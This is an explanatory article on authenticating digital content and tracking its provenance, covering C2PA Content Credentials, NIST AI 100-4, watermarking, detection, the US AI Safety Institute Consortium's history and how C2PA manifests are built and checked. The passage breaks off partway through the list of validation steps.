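# Authenticating digital content and tracking its provenance: Content Credentials, NIST AI 100-4 and their status in 2026

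## What does it mean to record where digital content came from?

Provenance tracking means recording where a piece of digital content came from and how it has changed since, so that other people can check the record. The word comes from the art trade, where a painting's provenance is the chain of its past owners. Interest in tracking the provenance of photographs, video, sound and text has grown because generative AI has made realistic imitations cheap to produce and hard to spot. Much of the current work centres on a technical standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies. Records that follow the standard are known publicly as Content Credentials.

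A picture from September 2026 illustrates the problem. On 23 September Donald Trump greeted the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, on a red carpet in Washington. AFP's *Trump's photo of Xi greeting carries signs of AI* credits Brendan Smialowski with a photograph of Trump grimacing as a military aircraft flew over. The next day Trump posted a picture of the same moment, without the grimace, on his social network, Truth Social. The AFP story, which also ran as The Straits Times' *Missing glove in Truth Social post?*, compares the posted picture with agency photographs. Trump wears a plain blue tie and one black glove in the posted picture, whereas the agency photographs show a striped tie and gloves on both hands. A woman in the background also has different shoes.

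Walter Scheirer of the University of Notre Dame compared the posted picture with the originals that news agencies held and was confident that someone had altered it. This worked because many cameras were present. At an event with one witness and one phone, there would have been nothing to compare. Matthew Stamm of Drexel University ran forensic software on the picture and reported "traces left by generative AI with high confidence". His method needs only the posted picture, but it yields a statistical judgement. As AFP reported them, neither analysis relied on any record that came with the picture.

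The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has supplied much of the vocabulary for such records. NIST's *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content* (2024) defines synthetic content as information, such as images, video, audio or text, "significantly altered or generated by algorithms, including by AI". The wording comes from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023. The Truth Social picture would meet this definition if Stamm and Scheirer are right. People can disagree about what counts as "significantly" altered, since even a crop can change what a photograph means. Provenance is the content's origin together with the history of changes to it. Content authentication is narrower. NIST uses the term for using provenance data to establish that content is authentic, which its glossary equates with not being synthetic. An authentic photograph with a false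 caption is therefore still authentic in this sense, even though it is misleading.

### Four ways to check a file

Four technical approaches are open to a recipient. They differ in what they leave behind and where they leave it.

| Approach | What it stores | Where | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metadata | Statements about the content: time, place, device, author, edits | Beside the content in the same file, or in an outside database | What has someone stated about this file's history? |
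| Watermark | A mark or a short code | In the pixels, sound or words themselves | Did a particular tool or owner mark this? |
| Fingerprint | A number computed from the content | In a database, next to notes about the original | Has anyone registered something that looks or sounds like this? |
| Detector | Nothing | Nowhere | Does this resemble what AI tools produce? |

Metadata is information about a file, separate from the content a viewer sees. Three formats for it are decades old or nearly so. Cameras write EXIF fields, which hold the exposure settings, the time and often the location. News and picture agencies use the fields of the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC) for credits and captions, and the council has added values for AI-made images. XMP, which Adobe developed, is a general container that editing programs use for similar purposes. None of the three has a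 built-in way to sign its contents, so a recipient cannot tell an original entry from a later one. Anyone with a photo editor can change a picture's date from 2019 to yesterday, and the file will keep no trace of the old date. Anyone can also delete the fields, and social media platforms often do so on upload, partly to protect users' privacy. Metadata is least useful for raw text, because it does not follow a paragraph copied from one document into another.

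A watermark records information by altering the content itself, rather than by adding separate fields. It may be overt, like the logo across a stock photograph, or covert. The simplest covert method hides a message in the last binary digit of many pixels' brightness values. An image file typically stores each value as a number from 0 to 255, and changing it by one is invisible. Ordinary compression destroys such a message, so newer schemes train one neural network to spread a faint pattern across the whole image and another to detect it. SynthID, which Google applies to the output of its AI tools, is one of these schemes. With some watermarks, software can detect only that the mark is present, while others carry an identifier that leads to a fuller record elsewhere.

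Finding an AI watermark in a picture is strong evidence that it was made with AI, but finding none is much weaker evidence that it wasn't. In January 2026, after US forces seized the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, a fake picture spread of him leaving a plane between men in fatigues. PolitiFact gave uncropped copies to Gemini, Google's AI assistant, which found the SynthID watermark and so identified the company whose tool was involved. The picture's maker had also posted that he created it with AI. Watermark checks are limited by which generators they cover. In October 2026, *Photo of elderly French couple ‘stripped and robbed’ during riots is AI*, from the British fact-checking charity Full Fact, described Google's checking tool as covering products of Google, OpenAI, NVIDIA and Kakao. The radio station LBC's *Fact check* on a supposed photograph of Paul McCartney with members of the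 band BTS described each company's tool as able to recognise only that company's own images. On either account, the tool would not detect a picture from a generator it doesn't cover.

Fingerprinting does not change the content. A hash is a short number computed from data of any length by a fixed procedure, and a fingerprint is a perceptual hash, which gives similar numbers for pictures that look similar. One simple method shrinks a photograph to an eight-by-eight grid of grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for each darker one, giving a string of 64 digits. A resized or compressed copy gives nearly the same string, so software can look for a match by counting how many digits differ. Technology companies already share databases of perceptual hashes to recognise known illegal images.

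This tolerance is also a weakness, because unrelated pictures can produce similar numbers. Microsoft's *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026) therefore recommends that a person review each possible match. Microsoft co-founded C2PA, which may bear on its researchers' comparison of the methods. A match also doesn't show which picture came first. If AFP had registered Smialowski's photograph, a lookup of the Truth Social picture might have found it as a near match, but a person would still have had to decide which of the two had been altered.

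A detector works from the content alone. Most detectors are programs trained on large sets of real and synthetic examples. They look for features such as the noise pattern of a camera's sensor or reflections that don't match the lighting, and they return a probability. Google also calls its SynthID reader a detector, but that tool searches for a watermark that a cooperating company embedded. Euronews (2026) reported that Gemini found Google's watermark in the Maduro picture, while the German start-up Detesia, whose software looks for signs of AI generation, found "substantial evidence" that the picture was synthetic.

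Detectors do best on the generators whose output they trained on. For images from other generators, NIST cited a 2023 paper that found accuracy of 61% to 70% and a 2022 paper that found 50% to 62%. Guessing would score 50% on a set split evenly between real and generated images. These figures are old for this field and cover particular tools and test sets, so they are a poor guide to how any one detector performs today. But in *Content Credentials* (2025), the US National Security Agency (NSA) and its Australian, Canadian and British counterparts called detection a passive approach that "will always be a cat and mouse game".

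### Signing a photograph

Of the four approaches, metadata can hold the most detail but is the easiest to falsify. Cryptography partly fixes this weakness, as an example with a four-pixel photograph can show.

Suppose a news agency's photograph has brightness values 12, 200, 45 and 90. The agency first computes a hash. In this toy version, it multiplies the first value by 1, the second by 2, the third by 3 and the fourth by 4, adds the results, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder. The sum is 907, and the remainder, 16, is the hash.

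The agency then creates a digital signature. It has a private key, the number 7, which it keeps secret, and a public key, the numbers 3 and 33, which it gives to everybody. To sign, it raises the hash, 16, to the power of its private key and again keeps the remainder after dividing by 33, which is 25. The agency sends out the photograph with the signature 25 attached.

A recipient checks the signature with two calculations. She hashes the photograph she received and gets 16. Then she raises the signature, 25, to the power of the public key, 3, and takes the remainder after dividing by 33. Since 25 cubed is 15,625, the remainder is 16. The two results match, so the holder of the private key signed exactly this photograph.

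Now someone changes one pixel from 45 to 46. The sum becomes 910 and the hash becomes 19, but the signature still gives 16, so the check fails.

Real systems differ from this in scale more than in principle. SHA-256, a common cryptographic hash, produces a number with 256 binary digits, about half of which flip when a single pixel changes. No one knows a practical way to make a second photograph with the same hash. The toy recipe has only 33 possible results, so a forger would find a match in minutes. Anyone can also work out the toy private key by noticing that 33 is 3 times 11. Real keys of this type use numbers hundreds of digits long, which nobody can factor in practice.

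The agency signs the picture rather than just attaching its hash because, as NIST points out, a forger could alter the picture, compute the new hash and write it over the old one. The forger can't produce the agency's signature without its private key. However, he could make his own key pair, sign the altered picture and claim that the public key belongs to the agency, and the signature would pass the mathematical check.

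A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party. An organisation called a certificate authority signs it after checking the party's identity. Web browsers use the same system to confirm that a bank's website belongs to that bank. The recipient's software checks whether the certificate can be traced to an authority on its list of trusted authorities. Anyone can issue themselves a certificate with a mathematically valid signature, so the software must warn the recipient when it cannot trace the certificate to a trusted authority.

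A failed check shows only that the data differ from what the agency signed, not how they differ or whether the difference matters. If a messaging service compresses the photograph, thousands of pixels change and the numbers no longer match, which is also what happens when a forger removes a grimace.

### What a valid signature leaves open

The agency can sign statements along with the picture. For example, it can add a line of metadata, "Washington, 23 September 2026", and sign a single hash of the photograph and the line together. If anyone later changes the date, the signature will no longer verify. But if an editor at the agency typed 22 September before signing, whether by mistake or to deceive, the signature on the wrong date would still verify.

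This difference between attestation and truth applies to everything built on signed metadata. An attestation is a statement that some party has put its name to. A signature shows who made the statement and that nobody has changed it since, but no computation on the file can establish whether the statement is accurate. NIST compares signing to a notary's work. The signature shows that the signer attested to the metadata at a certain time, assuming the clock was right. To conclude anything more, such as that the signer checked the facts first, the recipient has to rely on custom and on trust in the signer. Young and colleagues make the same distinction about C2PA's records, whose validation, they write, "is not proof that the content is true".

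If the White House had signed the Truth Social picture with a proper certificate, every check would have succeeded. A reader would have learned, correctly, that the White House issued the picture and that nobody had changed it since, but the glove would still be missing from it.

### Marking the synthetic and vouching for the real

People who call for provenance records usually want one of two things. Some want AI companies to mark what their tools produce so that viewers can recognise it. Others want photographers, broadcasters and public bodies to be able to show that their material is genuine. The two goals are easy to confuse because the same signed metadata can serve either, but they depend on different people and fail in different ways.

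Marking synthetic content depends on the makers of the tools, and someone who wants to deceive can strip the mark or use a generator that never adds one. NIST notes that most watermarking runs as extra software around the model, so anyone with the source code can switch it off. The marks will therefore be most reliable on pictures whose makers did not intend to deceive. An unmarked picture may be a photograph or may come from a generator that doesn't add marks.

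Vouching for real content depends on people who have something genuine to show and want the record to survive. A deceiver now has reason to forge a record, which is much harder than removing one because it requires somebody's private key or a dishonest certificate. Under this approach, AFP would sign Smialowski's photograph, and the Truth Social picture would carry no AFP signature. A reader who knew to look for the signature would have a reason to prefer the first, but no proof that the second was fake.

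Agencies differ somewhat on how much a viewer should infer from a missing record. NSA and its partners say that missing provenance should not by itself make media less trustworthy, because people withhold it for privacy or lack the equipment, though they expect that the public may come to suspect unsigned media anyway. NIST says that once records are widespread, their absence where one would expect them could become a signal in some contexts. These positions are compatible for now, while most cameras and files lack signed records. They would conflict if signing became normal, and eyewitnesses with old phones would be more likely to be doubted.

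Young and colleagues expect the emphasis to shift from marking AI output towards "certifying reality itself" as synthetic material comes to outnumber the rest. They also expect most media to become a mixture of real and synthetic material. The Truth Social picture may already be such a mixture, showing a real ceremony with a few details redrawn, and some phones apply AI to a photograph before the owner sees it. A list of what each device and program did to such a file describes it better than a label of "real" or "synthetic", provided that each of them adds its own accurate entry.

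## Why did the US AI Safety Institute Consortium take this up, and what did the NIST report find?

The US government took up provenance records partly to authenticate its own digital content. On 30 October 2023 President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on AI. Section 4.5, on synthetic content, aimed to build up the means of identifying and labelling what AI systems produce, and to establish the authenticity and provenance of digital content, "both synthetic and not synthetic", that the federal government makes or commissions (Federal Register, 2023).

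Biden gave the Secretary of Commerce 240 days to report to the White House on existing standards and tools in six areas, the first of which was "authenticating content and tracking its provenance". The Secretary then had 180 days to write guidance on the available tools and practices. After that, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, had another 180 days to issue guidance to agencies on labelling and authenticating what they publish. The OMB guidance would have had the most practical effect, because an agency that had to sign its photographs would have needed software, certificates and trained staff. Biden also asked the council that writes federal purchasing rules to consider amending them to match.

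The work fell to NIST, part of the Commerce Department. NIST was then also setting up the US AI Safety Institute and a consortium of outside organisations to support it. NIST says more than 600 organisations sent letters of interest. On 8 February 2024 the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the consortium with more than 200 members. The first membership list (NIST, 2024) included Adobe, Amazon, Apple and Anthropic, as well as Bank of America and a technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the trade union federation.

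One of the consortium's five working groups covered synthetic content. The others covered risk management for generative AI, evaluations of what models can do, red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. According to *AI Innovation Lab* (Tabassi, 2024), a set of slides by NIST's chief AI advisor, the groups' job was to "sustain, scale, and implement E.O. elements", meaning elements of the executive order. The plainest explanation of why the consortium took up the subject is that Biden had given NIST an assignment on synthetic content, and NIST set up a group to match.

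The consortium's work included judging standards for signed metadata, and some of its members had a commercial interest in the outcome because they take part in C2PA, the group behind the leading standard. According to TV Technology's *The AI Dilemma*, C2PA's participants include Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI, Adobe and Amazon. Adobe and Amazon were on the consortium's first member list, and MeriTalk, which covers government technology, counts Microsoft, Google and OpenAI among the consortium's members.

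### The draft, the commenters and the final report

NIST asked the public for information in December 2023 and released a draft of AI 100-4, *Reducing Risks Posed by Synthetic Content*, on 29 April 2024, less than three months after Raimondo's announcement. It invited comments until 2 June, asking among other things whether the draft covered the technical landscape and gave enough weight to social as well as technical concerns.

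Nearly fifty individuals and organisations replied, and NIST published their names. They included C2PA, Adobe and Truepic, which all promote signed records. Digimarc and Verance sell watermarking, and Pindrop sells tools for detecting fake voices. Three American music industry bodies sent a joint comment. The Electronic Privacy Information Center and the World Privacy Forum campaign against the kind of data collection that a detailed provenance record can involve, while Thorn and the National Center on Sexual Exploitation work against sexual abuse. These interests conflict. For example, a rights holder may want every copy of a song to carry a record of ownership, which a privacy campaigner may want people to be able to remove.

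In the draft's summary, NIST listed "asserting ownership of content" among four things the techniques could help with, and it counted copyright problems among the harms of synthetic content. The corresponding passages of the final version mention neither and concentrate on origin and history. NIST also added a warning to the final summary that the effectiveness of many of the techniques had not been fully examined, and that most "may be years away from widespread deployment on mobile devices". NIST thanked its commenters collectively, so it is hard to tell whether a particular comment led to any of these changes.

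NIST published the final version of AI 100-4 on 20 November 2024, as officials from nine national governments and the European Union were gathering in San Francisco for the first meeting of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The report is a non-binding survey of techniques, and NIST states in it that naming a product is not an endorsement. It was separate from the report to the White House that Biden had ordered, which the Secretary of Commerce was responsible for submitting. NIST described itself as a contributor to that report on its web page *Synthetic Content*.

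It is unclear how much the working group contributed. In the acknowledgements, NIST thanks "the community" and names ten staff members and guest researchers, and its publication record lists six authors, starting with Bilva Chandra and Jesse Dunietz. Neither credits a working group. Members could make their views known, as Adobe belonged to the consortium and also sent a public comment. But the consortium was new when the draft appeared, and the published documents attribute nothing in the text to it.

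NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* is no more helpful. It reports on a December 2024 meeting at the University of Maryland, when the consortium had more than 290 members. Synthetic content was still one of the consortium's five areas of work. The three developments NIST picked out from members' presentations were a template for voluntary risk reporting, research on evaluating chemical and biological misuse, and work on safeguards against deliberate misuse of models.

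### What NIST concluded about signed metadata

NIST divided the field into provenance tracking, which covers watermarks and metadata, and synthetic content detection. It also covered labels, testing, and ways to stop AI tools from producing sexual images of children or non-consenting adults. It described an ideal metadata system in which an image generator would record that it made a picture and when, each editing program would add its own changes, and a social media platform would show the whole history to anyone who asked. NIST called such a system challenging to build because every tool has to join a shared scheme and use it consistently.

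Even a complete chain would not prove that its entries are true. NIST wrote that their accuracy is typically not verifiable "even by cryptographic means", because a signer only attests to them. A camera may also sign a picture that its own AI has already altered. TV Technology gave broadcasters the same warning in 2026, adding that C2PA's records cannot show what happened to a video before the first signature.

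NIST described the C2PA specification as freely available, supported by open-source software, and able to cover images, audio and video. The coalition's central list of trusted certificate authorities was still in progress. NIST had little to report on whether the system worked. C2PA "has been evaluated mainly through a self-conducted harms modeling approach", in which the coalition considered who might be harmed by misuse of its own standard. NIST suggested that further analysis, threat evaluations or red-teaming could show whether the specification's assumptions hold, particularly on security and complexity, where outside experts had raised concerns.

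For those concerns, NIST links to a page by Infosys, an Indian IT company, and a comparison by the developers of SEAL, a rival format. SEAL signs a whole file at once and publishes the public key through the same system that mail servers use to check a sender's address. Its developers have an obvious interest in finding C2PA complicated, as C2PA does in finding its own harms manageable. SEAL's developers may still be right about the complexity, but a tester with no stake in either format could judge that better.

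NIST also described ways the signing process can fail even when the mathematics is sound. A malicious program could show a signer one picture, ask for her key and use it to sign a different one. A camera that signs pictures without an internet connection has to store its private key, which a thief can try to extract. NIST listed secure chips as a possible defence but noted that some experts doubt they would be enough.

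To protect privacy, C2PA recommends that tools create provenance records only when the user opts in. NIST pointed out that this is unenforceable, so a careless or dishonest toolmaker could claim to promote transparency while exposing its users. Checking a record can also expose the person who checks it. If the record links to a web address for further details, whoever runs that address can see who looked. Someone examining a leaked video could therefore alert the people most interested in knowing about the leak.

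The remaining problems concern scale. News organisations often buy pictures from freelancers and eyewitnesses, who are the least likely to have signing tools or certificates. NIST could not say how well the authorities that now certify websites could check the identities of large numbers of individuals, many of whom have no website, or how much the price of a certificate would deter these people. Databases that could keep a copy of a record after a platform deletes it were not yet widespread. Somebody will also have to convert old records to new file formats as the existing ones become outdated.

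### How should anyone test these tools?

The NIST report devotes a section to testing, and the techniques vary widely in how ready they are to be tested. Watermarks have established measures, such as how often a detector finds the mark in an untouched file, how often it still finds the mark after compression or a deliberate attack, and how much the mark degrades the picture.

Detectors that look for traces of AI are also measured for accuracy, but a good result can mislead. The detector gives each file a score, and the user chooses a cutoff above which a file counts as synthetic. A common measure is the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen synthetic file scores higher than a randomly chosen genuine one. NIST reported that some researchers think this kind of average hides the most important error, flagging a genuine file as synthetic. They prefer to fix the false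 positive rate, the share of genuine files wrongly flagged, and then measure the share of synthetic files the detector catches.

NIST left open whether catching 80% of synthetic files at a false positive rate of 1% would be good enough. Suppose a newsroom receives 10,000 pictures, of which 100 are synthetic. The detector catches 80 of those, but it also flags 1% of the 9,900 genuine pictures, which is 99, so more than half of the flagged pictures are genuine. If half of the 10,000 pictures were synthetic, the same detector would flag 4,000 synthetic pictures and only 50 genuine ones. This is why NIST wants test sets to resemble the material a tool will be used on, including pictures from generators whose output was not in the detector's training data. It also observed that a defence that survives some attacks may fail against others, and that mainstream tests often don't cover all known attacks.

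Metadata is easy to find, since it is either in the file or in a known database, but it is difficult to validate and interpret. The only method NIST mentioned for evaluating metadata recording was harms modelling, which is qualitative and looks for drawbacks. It does not measure how well a scheme delivers its benefits, and NIST called for additional approaches, including quantitative ones. For example, researchers could send a thousand signed photographs through services that people use and count how many arrive with their records intact. They could also show viewers the surviving records and count how many draw the right conclusion.

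### Six research opportunities, and what followed

NIST ended its discussion of metadata with six suggestions for research and development. The best later source for checking progress on several of them is the *Research agenda on risks from synthetic content*, which members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes published on 14 July 2025, eight months after NIST's report.

1. Explore whether metadata can practically accompany raw text, perhaps through a database that stores some kind of hash of each passage. The most visible move since then has been towards watermarks instead. Masnick (2026), in *How AI Watermark Mandates Could Unmask Journalists Who Never Touched AI*, discusses the marks that Anthropic began adding to AI-generated text because of European rules. Such a mark can indicate that a model wrote a passage, but it gives a human author no way to vouch for hers. The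 network noted in 2025 that existing text watermarks do not survive translation.

2. Work out which information is worth recording in which context, such as whether a detailed editing history helps anyone, and turn the answer into standards. In 2025 the network was still asking what provenance information people find useful and who should be able to see it.

3. Make signing on a device more secure, by protecting the keys and by finding a reliable way to timestamp a signature while the device is offline. Google has since taken up both parts. Its Pixel 10 phones, released in 2025, keep their signing keys in secure hardware and can timestamp a photograph without a connection. This is one maker's answer, and NIST had asked for methods that become standard.

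4. Model the threats to users' privacy and security more thoroughly. The human rights group WITNESS has done some of this from outside the industry. Masnick describes a scenario from its report on C2PA, in which a documentary filmmaker gives her name, email address and country when she installs production software that supports the standard. She later films evidence of corporate wrongdoing and wants to pass it to reporters anonymously. WITNESS generally supports transparency rules for AI, so its objection is to careless design rather than to provenance records as such.

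5. Establish best practice for weighing complete records against privacy, file size and complexity. A photograph that has passed through a dozen programs may carry a dozen entries, and removing the first to protect the photographer leaves a gap at the point that matters most. The network's account suggests that this remained unsettled in 2025. It listed among the difficulties how to retain the edits that different parties make, and how to keep metadata private and secure as files move between devices and platforms.

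6. Refine robust specifications, assess how effective they are, and standardise them. C2PA opened a programme in 2025 that checks whether products conform to its specification. A product can conform perfectly while its records vanish on upload or confuse the people who see them, so conformance is only part of what NIST had in mind. The network found "a notable lack of systematic, realistic and standardised evaluations" for provenance and detection techniques alike, and it proposed public benchmarks.

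None of this later work is credited to the consortium. Most of it came from companies and campaigners with their own reasons to act. The least progress has been on whether signed records do what people want them to do, which is the question that most needs a tester with no stake in the result.

### After the order

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The second of Biden's three steps, guidance on tools and practices for authenticating content, was due around then. The order's own deadlines, counted from a June report, put it in late December 2024, while the timetable in Tabassi's slides gave 26 January 2025.

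It is uncertain whether the Commerce Department ever completed the guidance. NIST does not mention it in its later accounts of the consortium. Officials had described AI 100-4 as the institute's "first synthetic content guidance report", so they may have thought the published survey met part of the duty. OMB's 180 days to complete the third step began only once the guidance existed, and the revocation ended the obligation either way. If OMB had written its rules, they would have applied to agencies' content and might well not have covered a picture on the president's own social media account, like the one of Xi Jinping's arrival.

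The money that governments and foundations had promised in San Francisco is also hard to follow. In a fact sheet for that meeting, NIST announced more than $11 million for research on risks from synthetic content:

| Donor | Commitment |
|---|---|
| United States, through its aid agency USAID | $3.8 million in one fiscal year |
| Knight Foundation | $3 million |
| South Korea | $1.8 million a year for four years |
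| Australia | $1.42 million a year |
| AI Safety Fund, backed by AI developers and philanthropies | $1 million |
| Omidyar Network | $250,000 |

These total $11.27 million counting one year of the Korean and Australian money, and more than $16 million counting all four Korean years. The total also overstates the funding for research on synthetic content. The American share, about a third of the smaller figure, was for building up safe and responsible AI in the countries where USAID worked, and such research was only one part of that. The Trump administration dismantled USAID during 2025, so it is doubtful that much of the American share reached this research. None of the money was set aside for signed metadata. South Korea's, for example, was for detecting and preventing synthetic content and reducing its risks.

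The United States chaired the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at its launch, and managing risks from synthetic content was one of the three topics on the first agenda. Australia and Canada led work on the full research agenda, which the network published the following July. The other supporters listed are France, the European Commission, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore and the United Kingdom, which leaves the United States as the only founding member missing. Supporters promised to consult the agenda when planning their research, but it is not binding, so a government could stay off the list without giving anything up. The US institute had just published the most detailed official survey of the subject, and the network gives no reason for the country's absence.

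The agenda covers four areas: safeguards inside AI models, evaluation of existing transparency techniques, how synthetic content and these techniques affect public trust, and new approaches. On provenance, it proposes mapping how C2PA, SEAL, watermarks and other schemes interact as files pass between them, on the grounds that security and privacy faults often appear only in those interactions. It also raises the possibility that people might use authentication systems to discredit genuine content, which NIST had touched on only lightly.

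US policy still covers part of the subject. The law firm Paul Hastings lists combating synthetic media in the legal system among the aims of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. But the institutions that had worked on AI 100-4 changed. The AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in mid-2025, and the consortium became the NIST AI Consortium on 29 May 2026. NIST said that it would concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption. FedScoop, which covers government technology, described a continuing trend away from safety.

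The renamed consortium has six task groups, none of which is about synthetic content or provenance. They cover draft standards for testing AI systems, annotation for assessing risks, methods of evaluation, the limitations of generative AI in intelligence analysis, documentation templates, and chemical and biological security. The intelligence analysis group's concerns include misinformation, but its purpose is to help analysts use language models with confidence. NIST describes the chemical and biological group as a restart of one from the earlier consortium but does not mention restarting the one on synthetic content.

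NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, last updated on 30 July 2026, said the agency expected activities to "resume in earnest" that August, which suggests that little had been happening before then. It also said that much of the previous work would continue, so some work on provenance could survive within another group. Members are unlikely to clarify this, because their amended agreements limit them to a single approved public statement about the consortium, which does not mention synthetic content, and require them to clear any opinion article with NIST first.

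## How does a C2PA Content Credential work?

To make a Content Credential, a program writes some statements about a file, lists them with a hash of each, and signs the list. This process is a small part of the C2PA specification, which has been revised twice since NIST published AI 100-4 and now runs to more than 270 pages. Most of the rest covers where to put the result in different types of file and how to check it later.

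Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021, according to its news archive. It published a draft specification that September and announced the first full version in January 2022. The latest version it has announced is 2.3, in February 2026.

Engineers call a Content Credential a manifest. The *C2PA Technical Specification* (C2PA, 2026) defines a manifest as a set of assertions, one claim and one claim signature, which software binds into a single verifiable unit.

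### The parts of the record

C2PA built the format mostly from existing standards because existing systems can adopt established technologies more easily, according to *C2PA Content Credentials Explained* (C2PA, 2025). The container is JUMBF, the JPEG Universal Metadata Box Format, an ISO standard. A box is a stretch of data that starts with its length and type, and one box can hold others, much as a folder can hold folders. Each box has a label, so one part of the record can point to another by its path. Most of the data inside the boxes is in CBOR, a compact binary format similar to JSON, the text format that web services use to exchange names and values.

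| Part | What it holds | Format |
|---|---|---|
| Manifest store | All the manifests that belong to one file | JUMBF |
| Assertion | One statement about the content | Usually CBOR; a form of JSON for camera data; an ordinary small image for a thumbnail |
| Claim | A list of the assertions with a hash of each, and the name of the program that made it | CBOR |
| Claim signature | The signature on the claim and the signer's certificate | COSE, a standard for signing with CBOR |
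| Timestamp | An outside authority's signed statement of when the signature existed | A standard token stored with the signature |

The program hashes each assertion, writes the hashes into the claim and signs the claim, so one signature protects the claim and all its assertions. If someone edits an assertion, its hash no longer matches the entry in the claim. If they also update the entry, the signature no longer matches the claim.

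The claim sorts its assertions into two lists, "created" and "gathered", and only the created ones count as the signer's own statements. Gathered assertions come from elsewhere in the workflow, such as a caption somebody typed. In C2PA's example, if a camera puts its GPS position in a created assertion, the signer is asserting that position. If the position appears only in the file's ordinary EXIF fields, the signer is not responsible for its accuracy, even when the signed hash covers those fields.

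One assertion in a standard manifest must be the hard binding, a cryptographic hash of the file that ties the manifest to that file's exact data. C2PA accepts the hash algorithms SHA-256, SHA-384 and SHA-512. Without this assertion, a forger could move a genuine manifest from one photograph to another.

A trusted timestamp lets a signature stay valid after its certificate expires. After signing, the program sends a hash, but not the photograph, to a time-stamping authority, which adds the time and signs the combination. If a certificate expires in December 2026, a photograph signed and timestamped that September will still pass in 2030, because the checking software uses the timestamp's date rather than the current one. Without a timestamp, the manifest stops being valid in December. A camera with no connection can record the time from its own clock, but checking software does not use that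 time to decide whether the certificate was in date.

### Where the record sits in a file

A JPEG file is a series of segments, each starting with a marker for its type. C2PA puts the manifest store in APP11 segments ahead of the picture data, and ordinary image viewers skip these segments. A segment's length field is two bytes long, so a segment can hold only about 65,000 bytes, and a larger store spans several.

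An MP4 video file is a series of boxes. The `mdat` box normally holds the pictures and sound, and the manifest store goes into a separate `uuid` box, a type meant for extra data.

Embedding creates a circular problem, because the manifest sits inside the file whose hash it has to contain. C2PA solves this by leaving the manifest's own bytes out of the hash. However, a program can't say which bytes to leave out until it knows how long the manifest is, and that depends on a signature it hasn't made yet. It therefore works in several passes:

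1. It builds the manifest with zeros in place of the hash and an oversized blank for the signature, for which C2PA suggests 25 kilobytes of padding.
2. It puts this draft into the file, which fixes the manifest's position and length.
3. It records which bytes to skip, hashes the rest of the file and writes the results over the zeros.
4. It signs the claim, writes the signature into the blank and trims the padding so that the total length stays the same.

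This works for a photograph or a short clip, but a streaming service cuts a film into chunks, and a player should be able to check the opening scene without downloading the rest. For these files C2PA can use a Merkle tree, which is a hierarchy of hashes. For a film of eight chunks, the program hashes each chunk, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then one. In the simplest arrangement, that last hash goes into the signed manifest. To check chunk 3, the player needs only three other hashes: the hash of chunk 4, the combined hash for chunks 1 and 2, and the combined hash for chunks 5 to 8. For a film of 1,024 chunks, it would need ten.

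### One photograph, three tools

Suppose a photographer covers a welcome ceremony, like the one in Washington, with a camera that supports C2PA.

When the photographer presses the shutter, the camera writes four assertions. One lists the actions performed and has a single entry, `c2pa.created`, with the digital source type `digitalCapture`, meaning that a camera recorded a real scene. A metadata assertion gives the camera model, time and location. The other two are a thumbnail and the hard binding. The camera signs the claim with a key stored on the device and embeds the manifest in the JPEG.

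**The editing program.** Her editor opens the photograph, crops it and uses a generative tool to fill one corner, where a railing was in the way. Before recording these edits, the program has to check the camera's manifest against the file, as any other checker would. It then writes a second manifest with its own thumbnail and a hard binding for the new pixels. This manifest lists `c2pa.opened` as its first action, followed by the crop and the fill. The fill has the source type `compositeWithTrainedAlgorithmicMedia`, which means that someone used generative AI to change part of an existing picture.

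The second manifest also contains an ingredient assertion. An ingredient is an earlier piece of content used to make a new one. The assertion points to the camera's manifest, includes a hash of it, marks the photograph as the parent of the new picture and records the result of the program's check. The program copies the camera's manifest into the new file's store and puts its own manifest last. C2PA calls the last manifest in the store the active manifest.

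When the publisher exports the picture for a website, its system shrinks the picture and compresses it again. The system also writes a third manifest, which has a new hard binding and entries for opening, resizing, re-encoding and publishing the picture, and which records the edited version as the parent.

| Manifest | Actions | Parent | AI declared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Camera | Created | None | No |
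| 2. Editing program | Opened, cropped, edited | Manifest 1 | Yes, on the fill |
| 3. Publisher's export (active) | Opened, resized, re-encoded, published | Manifest 2 | No |

Readers therefore receive a small JPEG containing three signed manifests. Only the middle one records the use of AI, so software that read only the active manifest would miss it.

The reader also has to rely on the editing program to have checked the original picture against its manifest. The edited file no longer contains the original pixels, so nobody can recompute the hash that the camera signed. Under C2PA, checking software tests the hard binding of only the active manifest. The evidence that an older manifest once matched its picture is the result that the next program recorded when it opened the file.

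An ingredient can be a component or an input instead of a parent. If the editor had pasted in a flag from another photograph, that photograph would be a component. A picture that someone gives an AI model as a reference is an input. A manifest can have many components and inputs but at most one parent.

C2PA relies on programs to make these links. The Content Authenticity Initiative, an Adobe-led group that promotes the standard, maintains an open-source signing tool. Since mid-2026 the tool has added the source file as a parent by default. Before then, developers had to tell it to do so.

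### How the record declares AI

The digital source type is a field attached to an action, and most of its values come from a list kept by the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC). C2PA added the field in October 2022. C2PA's *Implementation Guidance* gives the example of a wholly synthetic video, which is recorded with a `c2pa.created` action and the source type `trainedAlgorithmicMedia`. A record can also include a region of interest, which describes the part of the picture that an action affected. A reader could then learn, for example, that AI had filled a corner but had not changed the faces.

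The maker of a program decides which edits the program records in a Content Credential and when it applies an AI label. Since version 2.3, the C2PA specification has recommended that programs state whether their list of actions is complete. This helps when an honest program records only its main functions, because readers can see that the list is incomplete.

### Checking the record

C2PA calls software that checks a manifest a validator. It leaves most of the order of checking open, but a typical run goes as follows:

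1. **Find the manifest.** The validator looks in the standard place for the file type. If it finds two manifest stores in a JPEG, it treats both as invalid and carries on as though there were none.
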